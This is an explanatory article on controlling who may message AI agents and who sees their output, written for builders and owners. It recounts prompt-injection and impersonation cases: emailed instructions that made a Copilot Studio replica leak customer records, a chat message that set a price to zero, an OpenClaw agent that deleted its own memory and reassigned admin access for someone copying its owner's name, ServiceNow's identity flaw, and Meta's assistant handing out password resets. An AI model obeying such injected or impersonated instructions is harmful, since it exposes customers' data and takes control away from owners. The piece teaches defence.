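# Access control for AI agents by sender and audience

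## Senders, audiences and trust boundaries: the basic terms

Access control is the branch of computer security that determines who may use a system and what each person may do with it. In ordinary software, the rules attach to people and files, so that a clerk, for example, may open the order records but a visitor may not. An AI agent is a language model that is connected to data and tools and can take several steps towards a goal. These rules fit agents badly because agents act on text. Anyone who can put text in front of an agent has some chance of steering it, and anyone who can see its output may learn something from the data it can reach. Access control for agents therefore has to cover both senders and audiences. The sender is the person or system whose message starts or continues the agent's work. The audience is everyone who can see what the agent produces.

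### The parts of an agent

A language model takes in text and produces more text. The agent is the software around it. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes a program that prompts the model, processes the output (for instance by calling a function that the output selects) and includes the result in the next prompt. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) gives the example of an agent filing receipts from a business trip. It transcribes each photo, picks out the amount and the vendor, and submits the claim through the company's system. If the system flags a hotel bill as over the nightly cap, the agent may ask whether to look up the expenses policy on the shared drive, then use the policy to continue. Nobody scripted that last step; the agent took it in response to text from a tool. Agents are useful because such text can change what they do next, but this is also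 the root of their security problem.

Five parts of an agent matter for access control. The model chooses the next step. The context is everything the model can see when it chooses: the owner's standing instructions, the sender's message, the conversation so far, fetched documents, and the results of earlier steps. Tools are functions that the surrounding program runs at the model's request, such as searching a mailbox or issuing a refund. Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that make other systems accept those requests. Memory is text that the agent stores in one session (one continuous context) and loads in a later one. Anthropic divides an agent into four parts (model, tools, environment, and a "harness" of instructions and guardrails), but credentials and memory should be listed separately because each fails in its own way. *Inside the lethal trifecta*, McKerchar's article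 for the security company Sophos, compares a poisoned memory entry to a backdoor that opens in every session. For credentials, McKerchar recommends that the agent only name the tool it wants, while a separate process adds the secret and returns the answer.

A trust boundary is a line where someone must check incoming text, data or requests before relying on them. In its security guidance for Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, Microsoft draws these boundaries around the model service, the store of past conversations, the services that supply memories and documents, and whatever the tools connect to. The model is on the untrusted side. It can call any function the developer has provided and choose the arguments, so Microsoft tells developers to check those arguments as they would check input from website users.

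### Why instructions and data run together

Before a model processes its context, software joins all the pieces into one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that the model takes as input. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, observed that the model then cannot distinguish which text came from which source. Chat formats insert tags that mark a passage as coming from the system, the user, the assistant or a tool, and developers train models to prioritize some of these sources over others, but the tags are also tokens in the sequence. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) says that the same layers of the network process trusted and untrusted text, with no hard boundary between instructions and data.

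Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, that the resemblance misleads people. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the data separately so that the database never interprets the data as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token from all the text so far. David C thinks it quite possible that prompt injection will never be completely prevented.

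In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether tags determine how a model internally represents the source of a text. They trained small classifiers to identify a passage's tag from the model's internal activity, using identical passages under different tags so that the classifiers could not rely on wording. They then relabelled real user messages as tool output. If the tags determined the model's representation, the classifiers should have identified these messages as "tool". Instead, they gave "user" an average probability of 76–88% across four models, and "tool" never more than 20%. The confusion also predicted behaviour. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a private file, attackers succeeded 2% of the time when the planted command registered most weakly as user text and 70% when it registered most strongly.

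The four models had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, so the internal measurements are little direct evidence about larger ones. In a separate test of the same kind, plainly written commands succeeded at most 2% of the time against all but one of the models. Success rose to 56–70% when the planted text also imitated a more trusted source, and Ye and colleagues conclude that the earlier resistance came from familiarity with known attacks. This seems right, though a model that has memorised enough attacks is still harder to fool than one that has not.

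*Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) tested nine models and found that none had a dedicated mechanism for separating instructions from data. Rewording prompts and further training did not produce a model that separated the two reliably and stayed useful. *ASIDE* (2025) changes the architecture. An ordinary model converts a given token into the same list of numbers whether it belongs to an instruction or to data. ASIDE rotates the numbers for data tokens, so that each token is marked as one or the other, and its models scored better on separation even without safety training. Hines and colleagues also report good results from transforming untrusted text so that its origin stays visible throughout. These methods make a model less likely to obey instructions found in data, but an owner, meaning the person or organisation that configures the agent and can change or revoke its permissions,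 should still plan for a model that sometimes obeys whatever it reads.

### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions its owner or user did not authorise. In direct injection, the sender puts that text in their own message. In indirect injection, the text is in content that the agent reads for someone else. In David C's example, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate, without touching the recruiter's system, hides a sentence in their CV telling the model to approve them for interview. NIST makes the same distinction based on who mounts the attack. The primary user mounts a direct injection, while a third party mounts an indirect one, often with the primary user as the victim.

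A login check can keep a hostile stranger from messaging the agent, which removes one route for direct injection. It doesn't stop the instruction planted in the CV, because the recruiter who sent the request is who they claim to be, and the agent carries out the instruction with the recruiter's privileges.

An injected instruction can also be present in the context without having any effect. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* stresses the difference between the presence of an injection and a successful attack. Detecting hidden commands in incoming mail doesn't show that the agent would have obeyed them, and counting poisoned web pages doesn't show how many attacks succeeded.

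### The confused deputy and least privilege

A confused deputy is a program that has more rights than a requester and is led to use them on the requester's behalf. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which describes a compiler, a program that translates code, on a commercial timesharing computer. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it, destroying the billing information.

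The code worked as its programmers intended. Hardy attributes the problem to the fact that the compiler "serves two masters". It held some authority from the user and some from the system, and had no way to specify which it was using. His remedy was to replace the bare file name with a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. A user without the right to write to the billing file would have had no capability for it to give the compiler.

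David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". The compiler's designers could change how it received file names, but an agent receives its requests, its owner's rules and a stranger's email in one stream. He recommends a rule from an online exchange between the programmer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from a party, its privileges drop to that party's. An agent that reads email from any outsider would then have no privileged tools.

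Least privilege is the older and milder principle that each person or program should hold only the rights its task requires. The compiler violated it because it needed to write to only one file but could write to a whole directory. Narrower rights would have protected the billing records but not the statistics file, which a user could still have named and which Hardy notes also needs protection. Least privilege limits the damage a confused deputy can do but does not remove the confusion. Hiding an agent's credentials from it is similarly insufficient because, as McKerchar points out, a compromised agent can abuse an interface without knowing the secret behind it. The rights attached to that secret must therefore be narrow as well.

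### Five roles

The term "the user" can refer to several different people. The owner sets up the agent. The sender asks it for something. The author wrote a piece of text that the agent reads, and may not be the sender. The recipient gets the output, alone or as one of a larger audience. Another is the person whose data is involved, who may not know that the agent exists.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which limits how many risky properties an agent may combine, describes an imaginary Email-Bot that summarises new mail, searches old mail and sends replies. Its owner is its only sender. Its authors are everyone who has ever emailed the owner, including spammers. Its recipients are the people it writes to, and some of the data it handles belongs to the owner's correspondents. In Meta's attack scenario, a spam message leads the bot to forward the inbox to a stranger, even though the bot's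 only sender is authorised. Two of Meta's proposed remedies restrict the other roles. The bot could read mail only from trustworthy people, or it could write only to trusted recipients unless a human has checked the draft.

Passing on a request is also different from having the right to approve it. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a \$100 expense claim that no one has approved. A go-between can deliver a signed approval without being entitled to sign one. If the policy requires two signatures out of three, it takes two corrupt signatories to produce a valid approval. Even then, the money moves only if an agent requests the payment and the payment tool accepts the proof of approval. A valid proof shows that the right people signed, but what they signed may be false.

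*AuthorityLens* (2026) uses "principal" only for a human or model that holds authorisations and to which others can attribute the use of those authorisations. Owners and admitted senders are principals in this sense. Writing a web page that an agent reads does not make someone a principal, and nothing in that page should count as permission.

Chat formats do not record any of this. In Microsoft's guidance only system messages count as trusted; user, assistant and tool messages are all untrusted. The managing director and a passer-by both arrive as "user", a colleague's memo and a scam email both as "tool". The label shows the channel and leaves out the person, so the owner has to keep track of people somewhere other than in the model. That comes down to four questions:

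1. Who may send the agent a message?
2. What may a particular sender ask for?
3. Whose text does the agent read while doing it?
4. Who sees the result?

A strict answer to one can sit beside no answer to another. Email-Bot admits a single sender and reads text from the whole world.

### An invented example: the online shop

This example uses an invented shop with 30 staff and 20,000 customers. Its operations manager has set up two agents: a support agent in the website's chat window and an assistant in the staff messaging system. The manager has not yet restricted either agent beyond what the table shows.

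| | Support agent | Staff assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Who can message it | Any visitor to the website, logged in or not | The 30 staff |
| Data | Product catalogue and stock levels; delivery and returns policy; names, addresses and order histories of all customers | The same customer records; support tickets and chat transcripts; the shared customer-service mailbox; supplier contracts and purchase prices; the staff drive, including personnel files |
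| Tools | Look up an order; change a delivery address before dispatch; open a return; refund up to £50; pass a ticket to staff | Search all of the above; read web pages; send email; refund any amount; edit product listings; post in staff channels |
| Credentials | One account that can open any customer's record | One account for the order system, mailbox and drive |
| Memory | None between chats; each transcript goes into the ticket | Notes that carry over from one session to the next |

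Suppose a customer complains in a ticket that the courier left a parcel with a neighbour, and gives the neighbour's name and address. A warehouse worker asks the staff assistant to summarise the week's delivery complaints and post the summary in a channel that all staff can read. The operations manager is the owner, the warehouse worker is the sender, the customer is the author, and all 30 staff are recipients. Some of the data in the ticket belongs to the neighbour, who has never bought anything from the shop.

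## How customer-facing agents differ from internal agents

People outside the organisation can message a customer-facing agent, such as the online shop's support agent, while only staff can message an internal agent, such as the shop's staff assistant. Owners also tend to give the two kinds different access. *Workforce Agents vs. Customer Agents*, a guide from Aembit, which sells access control for software, points out that an internal agent often works across several systems in one task, while a conversation with a customer usually concerns only that customer's data. Aembit therefore names exposure of internal data as the main risk of internal agents, and leakage of data between customers as the main risk of customer-facing ones.

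| | Customer-facing agent | Internal agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who can send | Anyone who finds the chat window or mailbox, or anyone with a customer account | Staff to whom the owner has given access |
| How the owner identifies senders | Not at all, or by a customer login, a partner's directory or another system's credentials | By work account |
| How many are hostile | An unknown number, and the owner should assume some | Few, but anyone who steals a staff account joins them |
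| Whose data is in reach | Ideally the sender's own; in practice often every customer's | Customers', colleagues' and suppliers', and the organisation's own |
| Worst failure | One customer reads or changes another's records | Someone uses the agent's wide access throughout the organisation |
| Who can answer for it afterwards | Nobody, if the sender was anonymous; otherwise the account holder or partner | The employee who sent the request, though perhaps not the author of the text behind it |

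Even if few visitors are hostile, the owner of a public chat window has to plan for at least one patient attacker, because an attacker can try as often as they like, in a new session each time. An employee who does the same with an internal agent leaves a record of the attempts under their own name.

A name only helps afterwards if the organisation has kept a record. ITWeb's *Who answers for the AI agent your team built last week?*, an article from the consultancy Braintree, says that Copilot Studio, Microsoft's platform for building agents, logs administrative changes and the fact that a conversation took place, while the text of the conversation is in a separate tool. It adds that some channels produce no log and that the organisation chooses how long to keep everything.

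### Four kinds of outside sender

An anonymous visitor can be anyone who has the link. The owner can't tell whether two chats come from the same person and has little chance of finding a visitor later. Microsoft describes an agent without sign-in as one that can access only public information, which is a sensible rule. Under that rule, the shop's support agent could access only stock levels and the returns policy, which are already on the website. But the agent's one account can open any customer's record, even when the person asking has not logged in.

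A customer's login gives the owner a way to narrow that access. Aembit recommends that when customer A asks about an order, the agent receive a credential that opens only A's records and can't be reused for customer B. The agent's identity then determines which systems it can reach, and the customer's identity determines which records within them. Without this step, the login lets the shop identify a customer who read someone else's address, but doesn't prevent it.

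A person who is logged in and allowed to use an agent may still try to get something they are not entitled to. In December 2025, the security company Tenable (2025) tested a travel-booking agent built in Copilot Studio and changed a nightly price from \$1,000 to \$0 with a chat message. The agent had a tool that could edit the price list, though customers only need to read prices.

When an agent serves a business partner, the partner decides who the senders are. If the shop opens an agent to its courier firm, the courier issues the accounts, and the shop relies on it to close them when people leave. Copilot Studio normally turns away users from another tenant (an organisation's separate area of Microsoft's cloud). Microsoft's *Overview of multitenant mode in Copilot Studio (preview)* describes a setting that lets them in, which administrators can restrict to a list of named organisations.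 Microsoft turns off conversation transcripts in this mode to protect the partner's privacy, so the shop would have less evidence for enforcing its contract with the courier. The mode also can't yet use the sender's own access rights in connected services. The agent uses an identity supplied by the shop instead, so the courier's newest driver and its managing director can ask for the same data.

Another company's agent may also be the sender. In April 2026, Microsoft made A2A, a shared protocol for agents to find and call each other, generally available in Copilot Studio, according to Microsoft's *What's new in Copilot Studio*. Suppose a supplier's agent asks the shop's agent how many kettles are left. A credential can prove that the request came from the supplier's system, but not who originated it. An employee may have typed it, or the supplier's agent may have picked it up from an email.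 The shop can hold the supplier responsible under their contract, but it knows less about the request's author than it would about a customer typing into a chat window.

### The 2025 Copilot Studio demonstration

In October 2024 Microsoft released a video of a customer-service agent that the consultancy McKinsey had built in Copilot Studio. The agent monitored an inbox for clients' requests, looked up each client's earlier projects and emailed the request, with background, to a suitable consultant. The security company Zenity suspected the design was unsafe and built a simplified replica, which Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes. An email from anyone would start the replica. It had a file listing the employee responsible for each account, and tools for sending email and fetching records from Salesforce, a widely used customer database.

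Posing as outsiders, researchers at Zenity Labs emailed a replica of McKinsey's agent and got it to send back the names of its knowledge sources, then a list of its tools. With further emails, they obtained the entire account file, about ten rows long, and dozens of customer records, as many as fitted in one message. No employee had to click on or approve anything. *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records* (Mitchell, 2025) reports that the replica used a Salesforce test environment, so no real customer's data leaked. The test doesn't establish how McKinsey's own agent would have responded, since it may have had protections that the replica lacked.

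Zenity Labs advises owners to specify the exact addresses that can trigger an agent. That works for an inbox that serves a few known partners, but a customer-service inbox has to accept email from new customers. Restricting who the replica could email would have interfered less with its work, because its job was to forward requests to colleagues and it never needed to write to strangers. If its email tool could send only to staff addresses, the attackers would not have received the records by email, even if the model had followed all their instructions.

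Zenity reported the problem to Microsoft on 21 February 2025. Microsoft issued a fix on 24 April, rated the vulnerability critical and paid a bounty of \$8,000. Microsoft did not explain the fix, but Zenity's tests suggested that it was mainly a classifier that blocks injected instructions. The original emails stopped working. Zenity Labs expects other wordings to get through, which is plausible because an instruction can be phrased in many ways.

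*Pwn the Enterprise*, a summary of the talk that presented these results at the Black Hat and DEF CON security conferences in August 2025, adds that the researchers had found more than 3,500 Copilot Studio agents on the internet. Mitchell's article describes these agents as wide open to similar attacks, but the count only shows how many a stranger could locate, not how many held private data or would have obeyed. Zenity, which sells protection for such agents, says in promoting it that the demonstrated agent was misconfigured because untrusted people could reach it and it had privileged access. This diagnosis seems fair. Microsoft's fix made one kind of message less likely to work, but still left the builder to decide who could reach the agent and what it could access.

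### How builders set who can reach an agent

Copilot Studio's current defaults are stricter than the replica's settings. According to Microsoft, a new agent requires a Microsoft sign-in, calls connected services with each user's access rights, and stays private until its builder shares it. Builders can change these defaults, but a security scan warns them before publication if they have removed the sign-in, let the agent use their own credentials or shared it with the whole organisation.

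The choice of sign-in also determines whether the builder can pick out individual users:

| Sign-in setting | Who can chat | Can the builder choose individuals or groups? |
|---|---|---|
| No authentication | Anyone who has the link or finds the agent on a website | No |
| Authenticate with Microsoft | People signed in to Teams or another Microsoft service with a work account | Yes |
| Manual, with Entra ID (Microsoft's directory of work accounts) | People who sign in with a work account, including on other channels | Yes, if the builder makes sign-in compulsory |
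| Manual, with another provider | Anyone who can sign in with that provider | No |

A sign-in requirement can therefore restrict access much less than it seems to. If the provider is Google or Facebook, anyone can create an account and enter, though the owner does get some indication of who each user is.

Where builders can choose who uses an agent, they can admit named people, a security group or everyone in the organisation (Microsoft, *Share agents with other users*). Access to an agent doesn't extend to other agents that it calls. Gomez (2026) warns in *Copilot Studio* that builders have to share each of those separately, and that a demonstration may otherwise work for its owner but fail for colleagues. This is inconvenient, but it usefully prevents people from gaining access to a second agent just by gaining access to the first.

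Builders make an agent available outside their organization by adding channels, which according to Microsoft include a custom website, a mobile app, Slack and Telegram. Agent Builder, a simpler tool inside Microsoft 365 Copilot, lets people share agents only with colleagues. Microsoft's *Share and manage agents* directs anyone who wants to publish across several channels to Copilot Studio. On websites built with Microsoft Power Pages, the owner can use the site's existing visitor roles to decide whether anonymous or signed-in visitors see an agent.

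Owners should check these settings on each agent, because classic chatbots, an older type, start with no sign-in, and Microsoft's *Classic vs. new agent experience* describes two current ways of building agents on the same platform. The sign-in settings apply to chat, but an incoming email triggered Zenity's replica. Email has no sign-in screen, so the owner of a similar agent needs another way to limit who can trigger it or what it can do for a stranger.

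Microsoft lets administrators restrict which sign-in methods builders can choose in an environment, a separately administered space for agents and their data. The control is still in preview. *The Admin Control That Closes the Door Before "Hello"*, a Microsoft team blog post from June 2026, explains that the strictest option exists because manual sign-in shows visitors the builder's greeting before they have proved who they are. That is acceptable for an agent on a bank's public website, but an agent for staff should show strangers nothing. Published agents that don't comply stop responding when an administrator tightens the setting, so an organisation with both kinds in one environment may have to either keep a weak rule for its staff agents or let its customer-facing agents stop working. The post recommends separate environments for the two kinds.

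In *AGENTSEC06-BP03 Establish trust boundaries between agents*, from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, each agent's address has a policy that names the identities allowed to invoke it, with conditions such as belonging to the same zone. A second policy covers tools. When an agent calls a tool through AWS's gateway, a policy engine checks the caller's identity and trust level, so a caller that can reach an agent can't automatically use everything connected to it.

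### Hard cases

In a March 2026 article in Information Security Buzz, Itamar Apelblat, who runs the identity-security company Token Security, argues for lighter rules on internal agents. He says they work with known data and trusted identities, while external agents face untrusted input and prompt injection. He would let staff experiment under informal registers and usage guidelines, and keep strict controls for agents that customers use. But his first example of an internal agent sorts support tickets, which customers write, so it also takes input from outside the organisation.

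The shop's staff assistant has the same problem. Only staff can send it requests, but it also reads text written by customers and anyone else who knows the shop's email address. *Pwn the Enterprise* reports attacks on staff assistants through tickets, web forms and email. The shop's assistant has staff-level access when it reads such text and can issue refunds of any amount. In this respect, a hostile email to the staff assistant is more dangerous than a hostile chat message to the support agent, which can refund at most £50.

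It can be unclear whether contractors count as staff. Suppose the shop builds an agent that drafts replies to tickets for its support team, and an outsourcing firm supplies contractors to use it in December. They have accounts in the shop's directory, but they work for another employer and leave in January. If the manager shares the agent with everyone in the organisation, the contractors get access because they have accounts. Sharing it with a named group instead requires somebody to decide whether to include them.

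The contractors' access then depends on whose rights the agent uses. An agent with a service account, an identity with its own access rights, can show them anything that account can open. An agent with delegated permissions, meaning the requester's own access rights, shows them only what they could already open. This is safer, but ITWeb's article points out that past mistakes in file sharing still apply: if someone once shared a folder of salaries with the whole organisation, the agent will answer anyone's questions about salaries.

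An internal agent can also become customer-facing. Apelblat observes that companies are adapting staff agents for customers, which makes sense because the agents already have information about products and procedures. Suppose the shop puts its staff assistant on its website. The builder turns off sign-in so that visitors can use it, but the tools that rely on each user's own credentials then stop working, as Microsoft warns. If the builder fixes this by giving the agent the builder's credentials, the tools work again, but anonymous visitors get an employee's access. Copilot Studio's scan warns about both changes but lets the builder decide whether to make them. Administrators have been able to block the use of builders' credentials since 25 August 2026, according to a Microsoft notice that itelio reposted, but the block is off by default.

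The assistant's memory, including notes from months of staff sessions, would move to the website too. Apelblat recommends issuing new credentials and auditing permissions before such a move. Microsoft's *Where do I govern my Copilot Studio agents?* (2026) tells administrators to reassess data protections when an agent's sources, audience or capabilities change. For the shop, building a new agent for customers and copying over the product knowledge is safer, because removing access from the old agent requires someone to remember everything it ever received.

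"Internal" thus describes who can message an agent, though only roughly where contractors are involved. It doesn't describe who wrote the text the agent reads. Apelblat is right that known employees are less likely than strangers to attack an agent directly, and an owner can reasonably apply fewer checks to their ordinary requests. But trust in an employee doesn't extend to a ticket they ask the agent to summarise, which someone else may have written.

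### The case against trusting internal agents by default

AWS says a common mistake in systems with several agents is to treat every internal agent as trusted and set boundaries only around external ones. It rates the risk of leaving out such boundaries as high. It reasons that if all the agents inside an organisation accept each other's requests, an attacker who gains control of one can pass instructions to the rest, so the others are only as safe as the least protected agent.

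Suppose the shop's support agent can pass tickets straight to the staff assistant, which accepts them because they come from inside. A website visitor who misleads the support agent can then try for a refund far above that agent's own limit. This is the confused deputy problem again, with a second agent in the chain. Under AWS's scheme, the owner would sort agents into public, internal and privileged zones and list the connections between zones that the work requires. The support agent would be in the public zone, where it could open a ticket for a human to read, but the assistant's policy would refuse direct instructions from it.

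AWS adds that separating the networks isn't enough, because a network rule controls which machines can connect but doesn't verify who is calling. Gomez's experiment with an order-management demonstration in Copilot Studio shows how an owner can miss this. Three specialist agents, for sales, finance and inventory, shared one server with eight tools. Gomez allowed the sales agent four tools and the other agents two each, and the platform enforced these limits whatever the model tried to do. But Gomez found no matching check on the server, which had no key, token or record of identity. A program that called the server's address directly, instead of going through an agent, would have bypassed the limits.

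These checks take time to build, and Apelblat reasonably worries that production rules would stifle early experiments. He proposes restricting experiments to test or synthetic data. An agent with no real records and no connection to live systems can leak or damage little, so it does not need most of these boundaries. But a pilot connected to the real customer mailbox needs them from the first day, even if only two employees use it.

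## Deciding who may message an agent and checking who they are

An owner who wants to control who can message an agent needs two checks. Admission determines whether a sender may reach the model at all, and identification verifies that the sender is who they claim to be. An agent can have either without the other. The shop's support agent admits every visitor and identifies only those who log in. An agent that accepts messages only from the operations manager has a strict admission rule, but a stranger can get past it by using the manager's name if the software doesn't verify identity.

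### OpenClaw's rules for direct messages

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that people run on their own devices. It connects a language model to tools and to messaging services such as WhatsApp, Discord and Slack. OpenClaw's *Access control and allowlists* describes four policies for direct messages, and the owner chooses one for each channel. The software applies the policy before it processes a message, so a blocked message cannot influence the model.

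| Policy | What happens to an unknown sender | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Pairing (the default) | Receives a code; the agent ignores them until the owner approves it | A personal agent or a small team |
| Allowlist | The software blocks them and sends no code | A fixed set of known senders |
| Open | Gets in, like everyone else | A public agent |
| Disabled | The software ignores them, as it does all direct messages | An agent that works only in groups |

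In pairing, a stranger who writes to the agent gets a code. The owner can list the pending requests and approves one by entering its code. The software then adds the sender to a stored list for that channel, which it combines with any senders the owner has named in the settings. Codes expire after an hour. Writing again while a request is pending doesn't produce another code, and each channel holds at most three pending requests. The cap keeps strangers from flooding the owner with requests, one of which the owner might approve by mistake. It also means that three strangers could presumably fill the queue and keep a colleague waiting until the strangers' codes expire.

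How much an approval proves about a sender's identity depends on how the owner got the code. If a colleague reads it out over the phone, the owner learns that the account belongs to that colleague. But an owner who picks the request from the list because the name looks familiar knows only that somebody using that name wrote to the agent, and approving it lets in a sender whom nobody has identified.

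To switch on the open policy, the owner has to choose it and also put an asterisk, meaning everyone, in the channel's allowlist. The asterisk can also affect who may use slash commands, which are short typed commands that control the agent directly. OpenClaw accepts these only from authorised senders. Unless the owner has listed those senders separately, it uses the channel's allowlist, and if that list contains an asterisk or is empty, the commands are effectively open to everyone on the channel. An owner who only wants strangers to be able to ask questions therefore needs a separate list for commands.

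Pairing would be impractical for the shop's 20,000 customers because someone would have to approve each one by hand. A customer-facing agent needs the open policy or something like it. Admission then screens out few senders, so the owner has to rely on identification to decide whose orders the agent may open.

### Rules for groups

In a group chat, one person's message can trigger the agent in front of everyone else, so OpenClaw has separate settings for groups. One list names the groups the agent accepts, and another names the people who can trigger it inside a group. The owner can also require people to mention the agent before it responds. The software checks both lists before it looks for a mention. A reply to one of the agent's messages counts as a mention, but it doesn't exempt anyone from the list of permitted senders.

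This order is right because anyone in the group can type the agent's name, so a mention doesn't verify the sender. For rooms that strangers can join, OpenClaw recommends keeping either a sender list or the mention requirement, but only the list stops a hostile member from triggering the agent. The mention requirement mainly stops the agent from answering conversations that have nothing to do with it. Both settings control who can start the agent's work. A separate setting controls whether the model also sees other people's quoted messages.

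OpenClaw advises owners to base access on who is in the room, not on the type of channel. It considers it normal for any member of a private family or team room to trigger the agent. That is reasonable as long as the membership stays the same, but anyone who can invite people to the room can also give them access to the agent. According to OpenClaw's *Security*, most chat channels default to pairing for direct messages and an allowlist for groups, while a few workspace channels default to trusting everyone in the workspace. An owner who adds a channel therefore has to check its defaults. A built-in audit command reports settings that have drifted from the safe ones.

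### An approval that carried over

In early 2026, a flaw in OpenClaw let approval for direct messages count as approval for groups. GitLab's *OpenClaw has a BlueBubbles group allowlist mismatch via DM pairing-store fallback* (2026) describes the flaw, which involved BlueBubbles, a channel that connects the agent to Apple's iMessage. It affected owners who used pairing for direct messages and an allowlist for groups. When OpenClaw checked a sender in a group, it could accept people from the list of those approved for direct messages. Their messages and reactions could then reach the agent in the group, although the owner had never put them on the group's list.

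GitLab rates the flaw as medium severity, 4.3 out of 10, and lists version 2026.2.26 as the fix. Under OpenClaw's own security policy, the flaw was a limited inconsistency in authorisation, because it gave nobody control of the host machine and did not cross a boundary between separate customers. That classification is fair, since the owner had already agreed to let these people talk to the agent.

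Permission to message an agent in a private chat should not carry over to a group chat. Suppose a shop's manager lets a freelance photographer message an agent privately about a product shoot. The photographer is also in a group chat with the staff, where the manager has allowed only two buyers to trigger the agent. Only the photographer sees the agent's answers in the private chat, but an answer in the group would reach all the staff, who might act on it believing a buyer had asked. The audience and the likely requests differ between the two chats, so the manager needs to decide separately who may trigger the agent in each, and the software needs to keep the two lists apart.

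### Ranking the evidence of identity

Once a sender is allowed to message an agent, the agent may have to establish which customer or colleague is writing. The quality of the evidence varies widely, depending mostly on who vouches for it.

| Evidence, weakest first | Who stands behind it | What an impostor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Display name | The sender | To type another name |
| Claimed email address | The sender | To know the address |
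| Stable platform ID | The chat service | To take over the account on that service |
| Logged-in session | The organisation or its login provider | To steal the password or the session, and any second factor |
| Confirmation through a contact already on file | Whoever controls that mailbox or phone | To take over the mailbox or phone, or to get the record changed first |

Senders supply their own display names and claimed email addresses, so neither proves who they are. A platform ID is a number that a chat service assigns to each account and keeps when the user changes their name. It shows that a message comes from the same account as before, but not whose account it is. Someone has to link the ID to a person once, as the agent's owner does in a careful pairing. A login links the sender to a particular customer or staff record.

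A contact on file is a mailbox or phone number that the organisation recorded before the request arrived. It comes last in the table because it works best combined with a login. Someone who has stolen a session still can't enter a code sent to the owner's phone. On its own, the code shows only that the sender controls the phone, which may be stolen. A login is enough for a question about a delivery date, but changing the account's email address should require both a login and a code, because whoever controls the new address can use it to pass later checks.

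### A copied display name

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to impersonate an agent's owner by changing a display name. Twenty researchers spent two weeks probing OpenClaw agents in a laboratory. People other than the owners were meant to be able to talk to the agents, so rules about who could message them offered no protection. In the eighth case study, a researcher repeatedly asked an agent called Ash for sensitive information about other users. Ash refused and said that such requests should go to its owner, Chris. The researcher then changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash compared the user IDs, found that this was the same person as before, and refused again.

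The researcher then opened a new private channel under the copied name. In that channel, Ash had no access to the earlier conversation, including its own suspicions, and accepted the researcher as its owner because of the display name and the tone of the messages. It complied with a request to shut down, deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings and character, and let the researcher change its name and reassign administrative access.

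A single case doesn't show how often this would work, but the reason for the failure is clear enough. In the first channel, the model could compare IDs because the context happened to contain earlier messages with the researcher's ID, but in the second it had only a name. The owner had never told the agent which ID was Chris's, and no software outside the model compared the IDs.

Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's ID into the agent's standing instructions, so that it is available in every channel. They call this a partial remedy, because an agent that works across several services may not find a stable ID on each. The model would also still make the comparison itself, and a persuasive message might lead it to ignore the result. Ash could edit its own instruction files, so an attacker who got through once could replace the owner's ID with their own. It would be safer to have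 a few lines of code compare the sender's ID with the owner's before the agent can shut down or delete anything.

### An email address as proof

Agents that work across services need a way to recognise one person under several accounts. OpenClaw has a setting where the owner declares which accounts belong to the same person. In a company with thousands of employees, software usually links accounts automatically, and ServiceNow's BodySnatcher flaw arose in this automatic linking.

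ServiceNow sells software that companies use for IT support and other internal services. Its chatbot lets employees order hardware or file a support ticket from Slack or Microsoft Teams without logging in to ServiceNow. The software first checks a secret to confirm that the message comes from an approved connection, such as the company's link to Slack. It then matches the sender to a ServiceNow account, and the chatbot acts with that person's rights.

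In October 2025, Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni found that both checks were weak in the connections ServiceNow had added for AI agents. The first check relied on a secret that was the same for every customer and never changed. The second required only an email address. Anyone with the secret could therefore act as any employee, including an administrator, by giving that employee's address, without going through the company's own login or its second factor.

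AppOmni says these two faults were not very dangerous by themselves. An impostor could have sent a message to human support staff in an employee's name, but the reply would have gone to an address the impostor did not control. With an agent, the impostor did not need the reply, because the agent could do the whole job without a conversation. ServiceNow supplied every customer with an example agent that could create records in any table. In AppOmni's demonstration, an outsider posing as an administrator used it to create an account with full administrative rights.

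Admission had also failed. AppOmni found that any active ServiceNow agent would run if the apparent sender had the necessary permissions, even on channels where no one had deployed it. People had generally assumed that an agent would run only where it was deployed. A company could therefore be exposed through an example agent that none of its staff had ever used.

ServiceNow fixed the flaw on 30 October, a week after AppOmni's report, and removed the example agent. The Hacker News (2026) found no evidence that anyone had exploited it. AppOmni calls BodySnatcher the most severe AI-driven vulnerability to date, which is a strong claim given that there are no known victims. Its advice is still sound. It recommends requiring a second factor before linking accounts, approving agents before they go live and removing unused ones.

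The software around the agent had identified the sender as an administrator, and administrators were allowed to create accounts, so more resistance to prompt injection would not have helped ServiceNow's customers.

### The Instagram takeovers

Someone who has lost their password can't log in, so account recovery has to rely on other evidence of who they are. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* reports that in March 2026 Meta announced AI support, including password resets, for all Facebook and Instagram accounts. Attackers discovered that the AI assistant would send the means of resetting a password to an email address the requester supplied. They took over the accounts of the Obama White House, the cosmetics chain Sephora and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force, among many others.

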